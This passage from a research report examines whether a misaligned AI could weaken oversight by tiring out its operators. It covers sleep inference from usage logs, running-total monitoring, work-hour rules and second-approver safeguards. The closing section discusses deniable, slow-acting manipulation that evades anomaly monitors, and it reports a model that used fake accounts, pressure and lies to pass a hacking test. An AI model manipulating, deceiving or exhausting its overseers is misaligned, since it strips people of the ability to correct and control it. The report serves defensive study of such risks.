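But these effects are small compared with ordinary variation. Typing speed varied by 31% over a day. When Althoff and colleagues separated the influences on keystroke time, it varied by 18% with the time of day, 19% with the time since waking and only 5% with the time in bed. A slowdown of 4.8% is about 11 milliseconds per keystroke. That is easy to detect in millions of keystrokes from thousands of people, but in one operator's typing, it could just as well come from a new keyboard or a harder task.

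Typing errors don't solve the problem. Althoff and colleagues also looked at backspaces and misspelled searches, and the results were similar but noisier because these errors were less frequent. The study is also limited because it measured time in bed rather than sleep, and 94% of the users were male. But with a median age of 38, they probably resemble an AI company's engineers more than the students in most sleep experiments do.

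### Inferring sleep from a silent phone

Phones give a more direct sign of sleep, because people can't tap a screen while asleep. A program can treat a long gap in use at night as sleep. The method in *Trait-like nocturnal sleep behavior identified by combining wearable, phone-use, and self-report data* first finds the six hours of the day when a person usually touches their phone least. It then counts a gap of more than two hours with almost no taps as sleep if enough of the gap falls within those six hours.

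*Capturing sleep–wake cycles by using day-to-day smartphone touchscreen interactions* (Borger, Huber and Ghosh, 2019) compared a similar method with wrist trackers and sleep diaries for 79 people over about 1,400 nights. The table shows the share of the variation in one measure that the other explained, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| What the phone estimated | Agreement with wrist tracker | Agreement with sleep diary |
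|---|---|---|
| Time of falling asleep | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Time of waking | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Hours of sleep | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Phones were good at estimating when people slept but much worse at estimating how long. One reason is that errors at both ends of the night add up. If a program estimates that someone fell asleep 20 minutes later and woke 20 minutes earlier than they did, it undercounts their sleep by 40 minutes. For the typical person, the phone's estimate of sleep length was off by about 7%, or a little over half an hour a night.

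The start of sleep is usually harder to estimate than the end. *Sleep Activity Recognition and Characterization from Multi-Source Passively Sensed Data* (2023) attributes this to people's habit of checking their phones first thing in the morning, whereas at night they may put the phone down and lie awake. *WiSleep* (2021) lists other sources of error. Some people don't check their phones on waking, others wake in the night without touching them, and a phone may install an update while its owner is asleep.

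The errors can go in either direction. Borger and colleagues found that phones overestimated sleep for light users and underestimated it for heavy users, with the crossover at about 3,200 touches a day. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring* used phones to estimate that adolescents slept 8.7 hours a night, while an earlier study with wrist trackers had found 6.9 hours in other adolescents. Wrist trackers also make mistakes. Borger and colleagues found that nearly everyone sometimes used their phone while the tracker recorded them as asleep.

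A chatbot's records are much sparser than a phone's. *SensibleSleep* (2016), which infers sleep from how often people turn on their screens, works only for people who use their phones regularly while awake. Few people use a chatbot that regularly. If someone writes to one at 7 p.m. and again at 9 a.m., the 14-hour gap doesn't show how long they slept.

An operator who works with a coding agent all day leaves a more detailed record, but it still ends when she closes her laptop. Her last message shows she was awake then, but not when she fell asleep. Usage monitoring should therefore detect an agent that keeps her working late more easily than one that keeps her awake worrying. If she logs off after an alarming message at 9 p.m. and lies awake until 3 a.m., the record may look the same as if she had gone to bed early.

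Borger and colleagues also didn't test their method on shift workers or people with insomnia, and it can't detect naps. Engineers on call at night would be among the hardest people to monitor this way and among the most likely to be short of sleep.

### Chatbots at bedtime

No published study seems to link people's chatbot records to measurements of their sleep. The best recent data on night-time use are about children. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used a parental monitoring app to record the behaviour of 6,488 people aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025. Only 12.5% ever used an AI app between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. Those who used AI apps at all averaged about half a minute a night in those hours, but the heaviest night-time user averaged 84 minutes.

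AI apps made up an average of only 0.4% of these children's smartphone use, so for most of them the apps couldn't have displaced much sleep. They might have for a few children who used them much more than average. Maheux and colleagues didn't measure sleep. Their data are also more than a year and a half old, so use may have grown since.

In a 2026 survey by the mattress seller Amerisleep, *AI Use Before Bed & Sleep Quality*, people who regularly used chatbots in the hour before bed reported taking 34 minutes to fall asleep, compared with 22 minutes for people who avoided screens. ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI before bed be messing with your sleep* (2026) reports that only 127 of the 1,003 people surveyed were regular bedtime chatbot users.

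This is weak evidence because people are poor judges of how long they take to fall asleep and the comparison group used no screens, so the 12-minute difference may have nothing to do with AI. Screen use in general has a similar association with poor sleep. Medical Brief's *Sleep disruption linked to electronic devices* describes an American Cancer Society study of more than 122,000 adults, in which people who used screens (other than television) every day before bed were 33% more likely to report poor sleep.

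Some chatbots are designed to improve sleep. In *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, people reported better sleep, less severe insomnia and less daytime sleepiness after using one for two weeks. But the study had no control group, and only 44 of the 107 people who agreed to take part used the chatbot as intended. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a 2026 review, found no consistent evidence that chatbots improve sleep. In one of the two sleep studies it covers, sleep quality didn't change and the share of short sleepers rose by 6% after four weeks.

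If chatbots designed to change people's sleep have such uncertain effects after several weeks, a system that affected sleep only through its timing and workload might have small effects too. But keeping someone awake is probably easier than helping them sleep.

### How large would an effect have to be?

Suppose a company gives one group of people a new version of its AI and another group the old version, then compares their average bedtimes. The number of people it needs depends on how much bedtimes vary and how small a shift it wants to find:

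people per group = 15.7 × (spread / shift)²

The spread is the standard deviation of bedtimes between people. The figure 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which follows from the conventional choice of an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of detecting one when there is none.

The examples below assume a spread of 60 minutes, a round number chosen for illustration. The company would then need 15.7 × 6², or about 565, people in each group to detect a 10-minute shift. The same formula gives the smallest shift the company is likely to detect with groups of a given size.

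| Comparison | Size of each group | Smallest shift likely to show |
|---|---|---|
| Two small teams | 10 people | About 75 minutes |
| One person, before and after | 30 nights | About 43 minutes |
| Two large departments | 100 people | About 24 minutes |
| A medium-sized study | 565 people | 10 minutes |
| Users of a popular chatbot | 1 million people | About 14 seconds |

For the single person, the spread is how much her own bedtime varies from night to night, which is also 60 minutes in this example. Someone with more regular habits would be easier to monitor. If her bedtime varied by only 20 minutes, records from 30 nights before and 30 nights after would be enough to detect a shift of about 14 minutes. The calculation treats every night as independent, but one deadline can cause a whole week of late nights, so 30 real nights provide less information than it assumes.

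An effect on millions of users is therefore easy to find if someone looks for it. If training had rewarded a chatbot for long conversations and it was keeping people up a minute or two later on average, a large provider could detect that within days.

Targeting a few people makes an effect harder to see in an average. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to treat only 2% of its users badly. If a system delayed bedtime by an hour for only 2% of people, the average would shift by 1.2 minutes. Detecting that shift would take about 39,000 people per group. A popular chatbot has enough users for that, but a team of operators is too small. The average also wouldn't show who was affected, although the company could look for a growing number of very late nights.

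For a few operators, monitoring is more useful than the table might suggest. In the two-week sleep experiment described earlier, people who spent six hours in bed instead of eight ended up with attention as poor as after a night without sleep. One person's records would probably reveal a shift of 43 minutes within a month, so they should also reveal a loss of two hours a night, as long as she spent those hours using the system. The shifts that monitoring would miss are mostly smaller and should do less harm, though nobody has tested their effects over a year.

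### A running total for each person

Comparing two months works only if someone already knows when the change began. Factories have a similar problem with machines that slowly drift out of adjustment, and often use a cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of small deviations. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to statistical software, recommends the test for finding small shifts and gradual drifts.

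Applied to bedtimes, the test has four steps:

1. Work out the person's usual bedtime and how much it varies, from a period before the change that the company is worried about.
2. Each night, take the number of minutes by which the person was later than usual and subtract a small allowance, so that trivial lateness doesn't count.
3. Add the result to the running total, but set the total to zero if it would otherwise fall below zero.
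4. Raise an alarm if the total passes a threshold.

As a formula,

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + minutes later than usual − allowance)

Suppose the researcher's last message usually comes at midnight, with a spread of 60 minutes. The company sets the allowance at 0.25 standard deviations, or 15 minutes, and the threshold at 8 standard deviations, or 480 minutes. Her first five nights might look like this:

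| Last message | Minutes later than usual | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:40 a.m. | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 11:50 p.m. | −10 | −25 | 0 |
| 1:30 a.m. | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| 12:30 a.m. | 30 | 15 | 90 |
| 11:00 p.m. | −60 | −75 | 15 |

These nights are only 18 minutes later than usual on average, and the total is far below 480. But if her bedtime moved permanently to 12:30, the total would grow by about 15 minutes a night. The total can't fall below zero because otherwise a month of early nights would make it negative and delay the alarm for a later change.

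With these settings, the test would take about 29 nights on average to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, or 30 minutes. It would take about 11 nights to detect a one-hour shift and about five to detect a two-hour shift. If nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm about once every 740 nights.

One false alarm in two years is tolerable for one person, but 1,000 staff would have more than one every night and nearly 500 a year. If an AI began keeping one of them up half an hour later, about 39 others would have had false alarms before the system flagged her. Classifiers that scan conversations have the same difficulty with rare events.

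A higher threshold reduces the problem a great deal. By the same calculation, raising it from 8 to 12 standard deviations would have these effects:

| | Threshold of 8 | Threshold of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Average nights to find a 30-minute shift | 29 | 45 |
| Average nights between false alarms for one person | 740 | 5,700 |
| False alarms a year among 1,000 staff | Nearly 500 | About 64 |
| False alarms a year among 10 operators | About 5 | Fewer than 1 |

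Waiting another two weeks would cut false alarms by almost 90%. This makes the test practical for a small team. A company that wants to protect the ten people with the most control over a system could check every alarm.

The wait before an alarm also varies widely around its average. SigmaXL, another maker of statistical software, simulated a cumulative-sum test that ran for an average of about 370 observations before a false alarm. Half of the false alarms came within 255 observations.

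Real bedtimes would also trigger more alarms than these figures suggest, because the calculation assumes that bedtimes vary only by chance. People have babies, start new relationships, fall ill and take on urgent projects, all of which can shift bedtimes for months. An alarm in these cases would reflect a real change in sleep, but blaming the AI for it would be a mistake. HealthDay's *Just One More Episode* (2026) cites US government figures showing that 30.5% of adults slept less than seven hours a night in 2024 and about 15% had trouble falling asleep on most days.

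Each person's usage records need to be compared with their own baseline. *Passive vs Active Nighttime Smartphone Use as Markers of Next-Day Suicide Risk* reports large differences in night-time phone use between participants. Some used their phones mainly between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., others on and off all night, and others hardly at all. A rule that flagged everyone active after midnight would mostly find people who have always gone to bed late. If an operator has worked with an AI since her first day, her records can't provide a baseline from before she began working with it.

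### Did the AI cause it?

People who already can't sleep use chatbots at night, so the timing of use alone can't show that chatbots cause sleep loss. HealthDay reports a survey in which 45% of people said they reach for their phone when they can't sleep. In the case reports discussed earlier, a woman had already lost sleep because of work or travel before she spent more of her night using a chatbot.

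Some people who use chatbots late at night also have symptoms of depression. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 766 people who donated their conversations and completed a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the rest. Sehgal and colleagues can't say why, but they suggest insomnia, anxious thoughts, loneliness, caring for someone, shift work or different routines. They also can't tell whether using ChatGPT affected anyone's symptoms.

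Health questions follow a similar pattern. According to Microsoft AI's *Health Check*, emotions and wellbeing make up 3.4% of Copilot's health questions during the day and 5.2% at night, and questions about symptoms are also more common at night. The underlying study, by Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), covers more than 500,000 health conversations. In the usage records, someone awake at 3 a.m. with chest pain would look much like someone a chatbot had kept up talking.

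The best way to separate cause from coincidence is to assign people to versions of the AI at random. People with insomnia, new babies or work deadlines should then be about equally common in both groups, so any lasting difference in bedtime must come from either the versions or chance. Companies already compare versions of their products this way, so the extra cost could be small.

Such experiments can detect effects on how people use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomised study of ChatGPT, people spent more time with voice versions than with the text version, and they spent the most time with a voice version designed to be engaging. Average use was only about five minutes a day, so probably none of these versions reduced people's sleep much.

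Experiments at work are possible too. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) used meeting records to compare workers who received a licence for Microsoft's AI assistant with a control group. The licence had no clear effect on total meeting time, but people who had one were more likely to join meetings late or leave early. A similar experiment could measure how late people work. But if the control group could use another company's chatbot at home, the comparison would understate the effect of having AI at all.

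Contact between coworkers can also hide differences between the groups being compared. In some analyses in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), people used Copilot more when more of their coworkers had licences. If an agent kept one engineer up and she then sent questions to a colleague using a different version, both would have late nights. Assigning versions to whole teams instead of individuals would reduce this problem, but it would leave fewer independent groups to compare.

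When random assignment isn't practical, a company can stagger a release, giving the new version to one team in March, another in April and a third in May. If every team's bedtimes get later in March, the cause is probably something else, such as a shared deadline. The new version is a much more likely cause if each team's bedtimes get later only after it receives that version. The company should choose the order at random, since a team that volunteers to go first may already be the busiest.

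For a single operator, a company could randomise weeks instead of people. For example, the agent could hold its non-urgent messages until morning in some weeks and not in others. Under the assumptions above, 30 nights of each kind would reveal a difference of about 43 minutes. This would also show whether the messages themselves, rather than the general pressure of her job, delayed her bedtime.

All of these designs could also mislead if they measure bedtime only by the last message. ConsumerAffairs reports that one in three bedtime chatbot users had deliberately swapped social media for a chatbot. A more engaging version might lead more people to make this swap in the last half hour before bed, which would make their last message later without shortening their sleep. To rule that out, the company would need a measure of sleep that doesn't depend on the chatbot, such as wrist trackers worn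 by volunteers.

Even a proven effect on sleep wouldn't show that a system intended it, since people can also stay up because a tool is useful or because ordinary training made it behave in ways that keep them up. The effect would look more suspicious if it were concentrated among the people who control the system and on the nights before important decisions. But those people may also use the system the most for work, and important decisions can keep people up whether or not they use it. Usage records can help a company decide which system to investigate, but researchers would have to study the system itself to find out why it behaves as it does.

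### Privacy, and what the AI can learn

Monitoring that could protect operators would also give their employer information about their sleep, and possibly about their health. If an operator's last message of the day keeps getting later, that might point to insomnia, depression or a drinking problem. An employer could misuse even an accurate guess, for example when choosing whom to promote.

The guesses would often be wrong. Sehgal and colleagues tested whether the language in people's ChatGPT histories could identify those with at least moderate depressive symptoms. Their best model found about half of them, but only 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random. They concluded that its performance was too weak to justify screening anyone. The test used language, not timing, but the gap in night-time use was also modest, and the two groups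 overlapped a good deal.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing health data unless a specific exception applies. Information inferred from other data can count as health data, so a company that used message times to identify people with insomnia could well fall under the rule. An employee's consent may not be enough, because she may not feel free to refuse her employer. The regulation also restricts the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, such as billing or security.

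Researchers usually protect people's privacy by removing names and publishing only averages. Maheux and colleagues used de-identified data, and an ethics board allowed them to do so without asking each family for consent to the study. This works for thousands of people, but small groups are harder to protect as well as harder to study. In a team of ten, everyone may know who has a new baby or works late on Thursdays, so a record without a name could still identify someone. A company could let each operator see her own running total and decide whether to share it. That would protect her privacy but rely on her to act when she was tired.

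An AI could also use the same data to tell who is tired. For example, an agent that can check the clock may notice that a researcher wrote to it at 2 a.m. and again at 7 a.m.

People often give AI systems much more direct information about their health. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, such as sleep patterns or substance use. ChatGPT can also save facts about a user for later conversations, and it saved more than 95% of these entries without an explicit request from the user. It sometimes recorded a passing symptom as if it were a permanent trait, so a system might treat someone as an insomniac because of one bad week.

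An assistant that remembers someone sleeps badly might helpfully suggest leaving a difficult decision until morning, but a misaligned system could use the same fact to decide when to ask for something. Usage monitoring adds little to this risk if it relies on message times that the agent already sees. Wrist trackers add more, because they would reveal a bad night even when the operator hadn't written to the agent. Tracker data would therefore be the best evidence of whether an AI was reducing people's sleep, and also the most important data to keep from it.

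## Would ordinary workplace safeguards catch it?

Ordinary workplace safeguards would rarely reveal that an AI was wearing someone down, but they could prevent some of the resulting bad decisions. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals limit working hours because tired people make mistakes, and a limit works the same way whether the tiredness comes from a new baby, a deadline or an AI. Unlike usage monitoring, a rule against approving anything after a 16-hour day doesn't have to separate an AI's effect on sleep from everything else in a person's life.

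However, the evidence that such rules prevent harm is weaker than one might expect. Reported working hours at some AI companies are also well above what a nuclear plant could allow.

### Impairment from any cause

The US nuclear industry's fitness-for-duty rule, Part 26, is the clearest example of a safeguard that applies whatever the cause of impairment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to provide reasonable assurance that staff are not impaired "from any cause" that could affect their work. If someone appears impaired, the plant must immediately stop them from performing the duties the rule covers.

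A petitioner asked the commission to add more synthetic drugs to its tests. The commission plans to deny the request, partly because plants must already act on visible impairment, whatever substance caused it. An AI company could similarly take an exhausted operator off approvals for a day without first determining whether an AI had caused the exhaustion.

The rule originally covered only drugs and alcohol. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*, it dates from the late 1980s, when Congress was worried about reports of illegal drug use at plants. In 1999 Barry Quigley, who worked at a plant in Illinois, petitioned for the rule to limit work hours also, and the commission added limits in 2008. The table compares the main limits in eCFR's *Work hours*, the online text of the rule, with those for US passenger airline pilots and doctors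 in training.

| | Nuclear plant staff | Airline pilots (crew of two) | Doctors in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest stretch | 16 hours in any 24 | 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on start time and number of flights | 24 hours, plus up to 4 to hand over patients |
| Weekly limit | 72 hours in any 7 days | 60 hours of flight duty in any 7 days | 80 hours, averaged over 4 weeks |
| Rest between shifts | 10 hours, or 8 when a crew changes schedule | 10 hours, with a chance to sleep for 8 | 14 hours after a 24-hour shift |
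| Longer break | 34 hours in any 9 days | 30 hours in any 7 days | 1 day in 7, on average |

Nuclear plants must also either give staff a minimum number of days off or keep their average week to 54 hours. A supervisor can waive some limits, but only after assessing the person face to face in the four hours before the extra work starts. The plant must record its reasons for the waiver.

Besides limiting working hours, plants test staff for drugs and alcohol before giving them access, at random, and when there is a specific reason for suspicion. The blood alcohol limit is 0.04%, or 0.02% for someone who has been at work for two hours, and staff may not drink in the five hours before a scheduled shift. Plants also train staff to notice and report signs of impairment in each other.

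The commission may soon relax some of these requirements. In June 2026 it proposed less frequent random testing for most staff, except those in critical safety or security jobs, and proposed that plants no longer have to send it annual reports on fatigue.

Before each flight, airline pilots must state that they are fit for duty, and airlines can't let them fly if they report being too tired. This safeguard relies on pilots noticing their own tiredness, which people seem to do poorly after weeks of short nights.

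### Drinking, drugs and secrets

A breath test at work would catch an operator who was drunk while reviewing code, but not one who drank heavily every evening, slept badly and arrived sober. US security clearance guidelines are better suited to the second case because they cover patterns of behaviour over time.

The current guidelines, in force since June 2017, set no maximum number of drinks. They treat alcohol as a concern when it leads to incidents such as drunk driving, when someone drinks habitually or in binges to the point of impaired judgment, or when a clinician diagnoses an alcohol use disorder. Illegal drug use and misuse of prescription drugs are also concerns. A person can address these concerns by, for example, acknowledging the problem, completing treatment and showing that their behaviour has changed.

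A separate guideline on personal conduct treats concealed behaviour as a concern when it makes someone vulnerable to exploitation or duress, which covers blackmail fairly directly. An operator whose employer already knows about her drinking, and has helped her get treatment, has much less to fear from an AI that threatens to reveal it.

But strict rules can make workers easier to blackmail. If an operator would lose her job for admitting to a drinking problem, she has a stronger reason to hide it, and anyone who finds out has more leverage over her. A company worried about blackmail should probably promise that people who come forward will keep their jobs, even if they temporarily lose the power to approve things.

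### Do colleagues notice?

People can see tiredness in a face, but not very reliably. In a 2010 experiment by John Axelsson and colleagues, 65 observers rated photographs of 23 people taken after a normal night's sleep and after 31 hours awake. On a 100-point scale, they rated the sleep-deprived faces 53 for tiredness and the rested ones 44. A difference that small is clear on average but would be easy to miss in one person, and 31 hours awake is much more severe than a few weeks of slightly short nights.

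A colleague has more evidence than a photograph, including how someone talks and what she is usually like. But if an operator works from home, her colleagues may see little except her text messages. And if a whole team is exhausted before a product launch, nobody in it will stand out.

### The trials of doctors' hours

The largest experiments on working hours involved American doctors in training. In the FIRST trial, researchers randomly assigned 117 surgical training programmes in 2014–15 to keep the standard limits or to drop the rules on maximum shift length and time off between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had a serious complication without those rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard limits.

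*Patient Safety Outcomes under Flexible and Standard Resident Duty-Hour Rules* (Silber, Bellini and colleagues, 2019) reported a similar trial, iCOMPARE, in 63 internal medicine programmes. The standard rules limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts, while the flexible rules allowed longer ones. Patient deaths within 30 days again did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Some critics thought iCOMPARE's safety standard was too lenient. The trial tested whether longer shifts were "noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a stated margin, which for deaths was one percentage point. Landrigan and Czeisler (2019), in *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, called that threshold unreasonable, arguing that errors cause fewer than a quarter of deaths even by the highest estimates. If mortality is 12.5% and errors cause a quarter of it, fatal errors would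 have to rise by about a third to raise mortality by one point. The trial could therefore have missed a serious increase in errors.

A more basic reason not to conclude that tiredness is harmless is that both groups in iCOMPARE worked under the same 80-hour weekly limit and slept almost equally long. According to Soon's *Why Do the Doctor Duty-Hour Trials Disagree?*, interns wearing wrist trackers averaged 6.85 hours of sleep per 24 hours under the flexible rules and 7.03 under the standard ones, a difference of 11 minutes. The trial mostly tested whether rearranging long hours matters, so it provides little evidence about the effects of getting substantially more sleep.

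A third trial, reported by Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, took place in children's intensive care units. It compared schedules that included shifts of 24 hours or more with schedules that limited shifts to 16 hours. Residents on the shorter shifts did sleep more, and they did better on tests of alertness, but they made more serious errors. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts* reports that safety worsened only at some hospitals, and that a key factor seemed to be the number of patients per resident, which the shorter shifts had increased. The result is more credible because it went against what the researchers expected.

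*The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised. Shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with 16% lower odds of a patient dying within 30 days, but that estimate comes mostly from observational studies, in which hospitals may have improved for other reasons. The randomised trials showed no benefit. The review also describes a non-randomised study of first-year residents in which shorter shifts and working weeks were associated with 18% fewer lapses of attention and 24% fewer car crashes.

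Lapses of attention are probably a better guide than deaths to whether limiting an operator's hours would help. A resident's mistake has to get past nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors before it kills anyone, whereas an operator's approval can take effect at once. So a limit on hours would probably help an operator somewhat, as long as it didn't leave her with more to review each hour.

### Working hours at AI companies

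Reports of very long hours at the leading AI companies are common. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* summarises an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that many top researchers worked 80 to 100 hours a week, though many said they chose to. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told Gemini staff in February 2025 that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025).

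More recent accounts are similar. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) describes BBC interviews with current and former staff. A former OpenAI employee reported working at least 70 hours most weeks. Some interviewees from OpenAI and Anthropic said that pushes to finish a product could last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week. Neither company responded to the BBC.

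A 90-hour week would break the weekly limits for both nuclear staff and pilots, and four such weeks in a row would also break the limit for doctors. Working 70 hours every week would fall just under the nuclear industry's 72-hour weekly limit but exceed its 54-hour limit on average hours. These hours come from a few people's accounts, and those with the worst hours may be the most willing to talk to reporters, so the accounts don't show how much a typical operator works.

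The strain also affects people who test AI systems from outside the companies. Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute went on sick leave because of stress, caused partly by the intense schedule for testing unreleased models and worry about what the models could do. An experienced tester who is on leave can't be talked into anything, but she also isn't there to find problems with the models.

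In all these accounts, ambition, competition and fear are enough to explain the exhaustion. A misaligned AI at such a company might therefore have plenty of tiredness to exploit without causing any.

US federal law sets no limit on adults' working hours, as *The Asia Business Daily* notes, so it wouldn't prevent these schedules. Companies would have to set their own limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares what AI companies have publicly promised, including on the capabilities that should trigger extra precautions and the security of model weights. It doesn't identify rest or fitness for duty as common elements, although a company could have an internal rule on them.

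These companies are more familiar with requiring a second person's approval. In May 2025, Anthropic listed "two-party authorization" among the measures it uses to protect model weights from theft. This is meant to stop one dishonest or compromised person from acting alone. It could also catch an exhausted person's mistake, but only if the second person is less exhausted.

### What a rested second approver adds

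As a made-up example, suppose a rested reviewer misses 10% of dangerous requests and a tired one misses 30%. If two reviewers err independently, the chance that a dangerous request gets past both is the product of their miss rates.

| Who has to approve | Dangerous requests that get through |
|---|---|
| One rested person | 10% |
| One tired person | 30% |
| Two rested people | 1% |
| One tired and one rested person | 3% |
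| Two tired people | 9% |

A tired person deciding alone approves 20 more of every 100 dangerous requests than she would if rested. If a rested colleague must also approve them, only two more get through because of her tiredness. An AI would therefore gain much less from wearing her down, even if nobody suspected it. Two tired people, however, do only about as well as one rested person.

The calculation depends heavily on the two reviewers judging independently. If both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, they may make the same mistake, and in the worst case the second review adds nothing. Each reviewer should check the logs or code before seeing what the other decided.

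The second reviewer also has to understand the work. *Does our sleep debt affect patients' safety?* cites a New York study in which complications were more common when another resident was covering for the patient's usual one. A tired doctor who knows the patient may do better than a rested one who doesn't. In the FIRST trial, 46% of residents under the standard limits on hours reported handing off active patient problems, compared with 32% under the flexible rules. Shorter hours at an AI company would also mean more handovers, and someone who inherits a project at 6 p.m. may not notice that the agent's behavior has changed since last week.

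Waiting is a simpler safeguard. If a request to copy model weights can't take effect until the operator confirms it the next morning, she can reconsider it after some sleep. This works best for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse. It would be a poor rule for an urgent security fix, and it helps little if she has been short of sleep for a month.

### When everyone is tired

Before a big release, the people who understand a system best are often all working late, so the second approver is likely to be as tired as the first. To get a rested second approver, the company would need to keep someone who knows the project well enough to review it on a normal schedule, or borrow a reviewer from another team. Either option takes up staff time when the pressure to use everyone is greatest.

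Even the nuclear industry relaxes its rules on rest when there is a lot to do. During the first 60 days of a planned shutdown for maintenance or refuelling, plants can give workers fewer days off than usually required, but must still give some. The daily and weekly limits on working hours still apply.

Limits on hours also don't guarantee sleep. Someone with a 10-hour break, an hour's commute each way and two hours of meals and family life has six hours left for bed, which was too little to protect attention in the two-week experiment described earlier. A plant also doesn't have to count unscheduled work from home, such as a phone call asking for technical help, if it totals no more than about 30 minutes in a single break. An AI may need no more contact than that to keep an operator awake with alarming messages. A rule that stops non-urgent messages from reaching operators at night would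 prevent this more directly than a limit on hours.

### When the AI sets the workload

An AI that produces more work for people to check can make the checking worse without anyone working longer hours. Suppose an operator reviews 40 requests in eight hours, or 12 minutes each. If the agents she supervises start sending 80, she has six minutes for each, but her recorded hours stay the same. The trial in children's intensive care units points to this risk, because better-rested doctors with more patients made more errors.

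AI companies' output has grown much faster than their staff's working hours could. Digital Trends' *Tech giants are gaga over AI* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people still read all of it in the same total time, they would spend an eighth as long on each line. In practice, they presumably read a smaller share of it and leave more to automated checks, which saves them from exhaustion but means trusting another AI.

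The same article describes an unfinished study by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who followed a 200-person technology company for eight months. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on more and began working during their breaks, often without a manager asking them to. Nothing suggests that the AI was aiming for this. The study shows that a tool can increase people's workload just by making more work possible, so a company couldn't treat a growing workload as a sign of misalignment.

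An AI company could limit its reviewers' load, for example by capping how many high-stakes requests one person may decide in a day and making the rest wait. The cap only helps if unreviewed work stops instead of going ahead by default. It would also slow the company down, and managers competing with other laboratories would be tempted to raise it. Nuclear plants have to review each year whether they have enough staff for the jobs covered by their limits on working hours. A similar review of AI oversight would have to count requests per reviewer as well as hours, and the figures should come from records that the supervised AI can't edit.

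## Would a capable misaligned AI choose this route?

A capable misaligned AI would probably seldom choose to wear an operator down. It can usually gain more through argument and trust, and people at AI companies already work such long hours that it could wait for them to get tired on their own. Tiring people out looks more attractive for an AI that controls their workload or needs them to overlook something. "Choose" here means only that the system compares ways of reaching its goal and acts on the comparison. A system could also wear people down without comparing anything.

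### Reasons to expect it

Weaker oversight would help an AI pursue almost any goal that a company would want to stop. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned AI inside a company would therefore probably try to manipulate staff, and that without targeted defences it would probably succeed within a few years. People are often the weakest part of a computer system's security, and employees at every level talk to the AI. The argument assumes that the AI has a goal of its own. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that this kind of risk may never arise if the system has no motivation.

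At least one model has already tried to manipulate real people without being told to. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project in order to pass a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. It submitted the code from one fake account, endorsed it from a second, emailed the project's maintainer to press for approval and falsely reassured a user who asked questions. The people involved were vigilant enough to stop it. In a later simulated test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar willingness to deceive.

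*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cautions that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test won't necessarily do so in deployment. That caution applies less here because the people Mythos 5 contacted were real. But the model lied and applied pressure, and didn't try to tire anyone out, though a hacking test gives a model little reason to try slow methods.

The physiological route would appeal to an AI mainly because the AI could plausibly deny it. A fake account proves deception once someone finds it, whereas a researcher's month of bad sleep has many possible causes, and even her full conversation history might not show whether the AI was one of them. An AI might accept a smaller effect to reduce its risk of being blamed. Dassanayake and colleagues also warn that attacks which build up over many interactions can get past monitors designed to spot single anomalies.

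Published defences mostly overlook the possibility too. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure human oversight of AI*, a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treat human oversight as a possible target for attackers. They say that overseers need self-control and that fatigue or intoxication can impair it, but the attacks on self-control they list are stolen credentials, social engineering and coercion. None involves making the overseer tired, although they call the list a starting point. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* reviews a sample safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, which did not consider harmful AI influence over employees.

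Charles Manson, the American cult leader whose followers committed a series of murders in 1969, is also a loose human precedent. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how an AI could gain power by influencing people, uses him as an example of how persuasion often involves more than words. In the commenter's view, Manson took over his followers' minds through drugs and power games, in a way that arguments about their interests can't explain.

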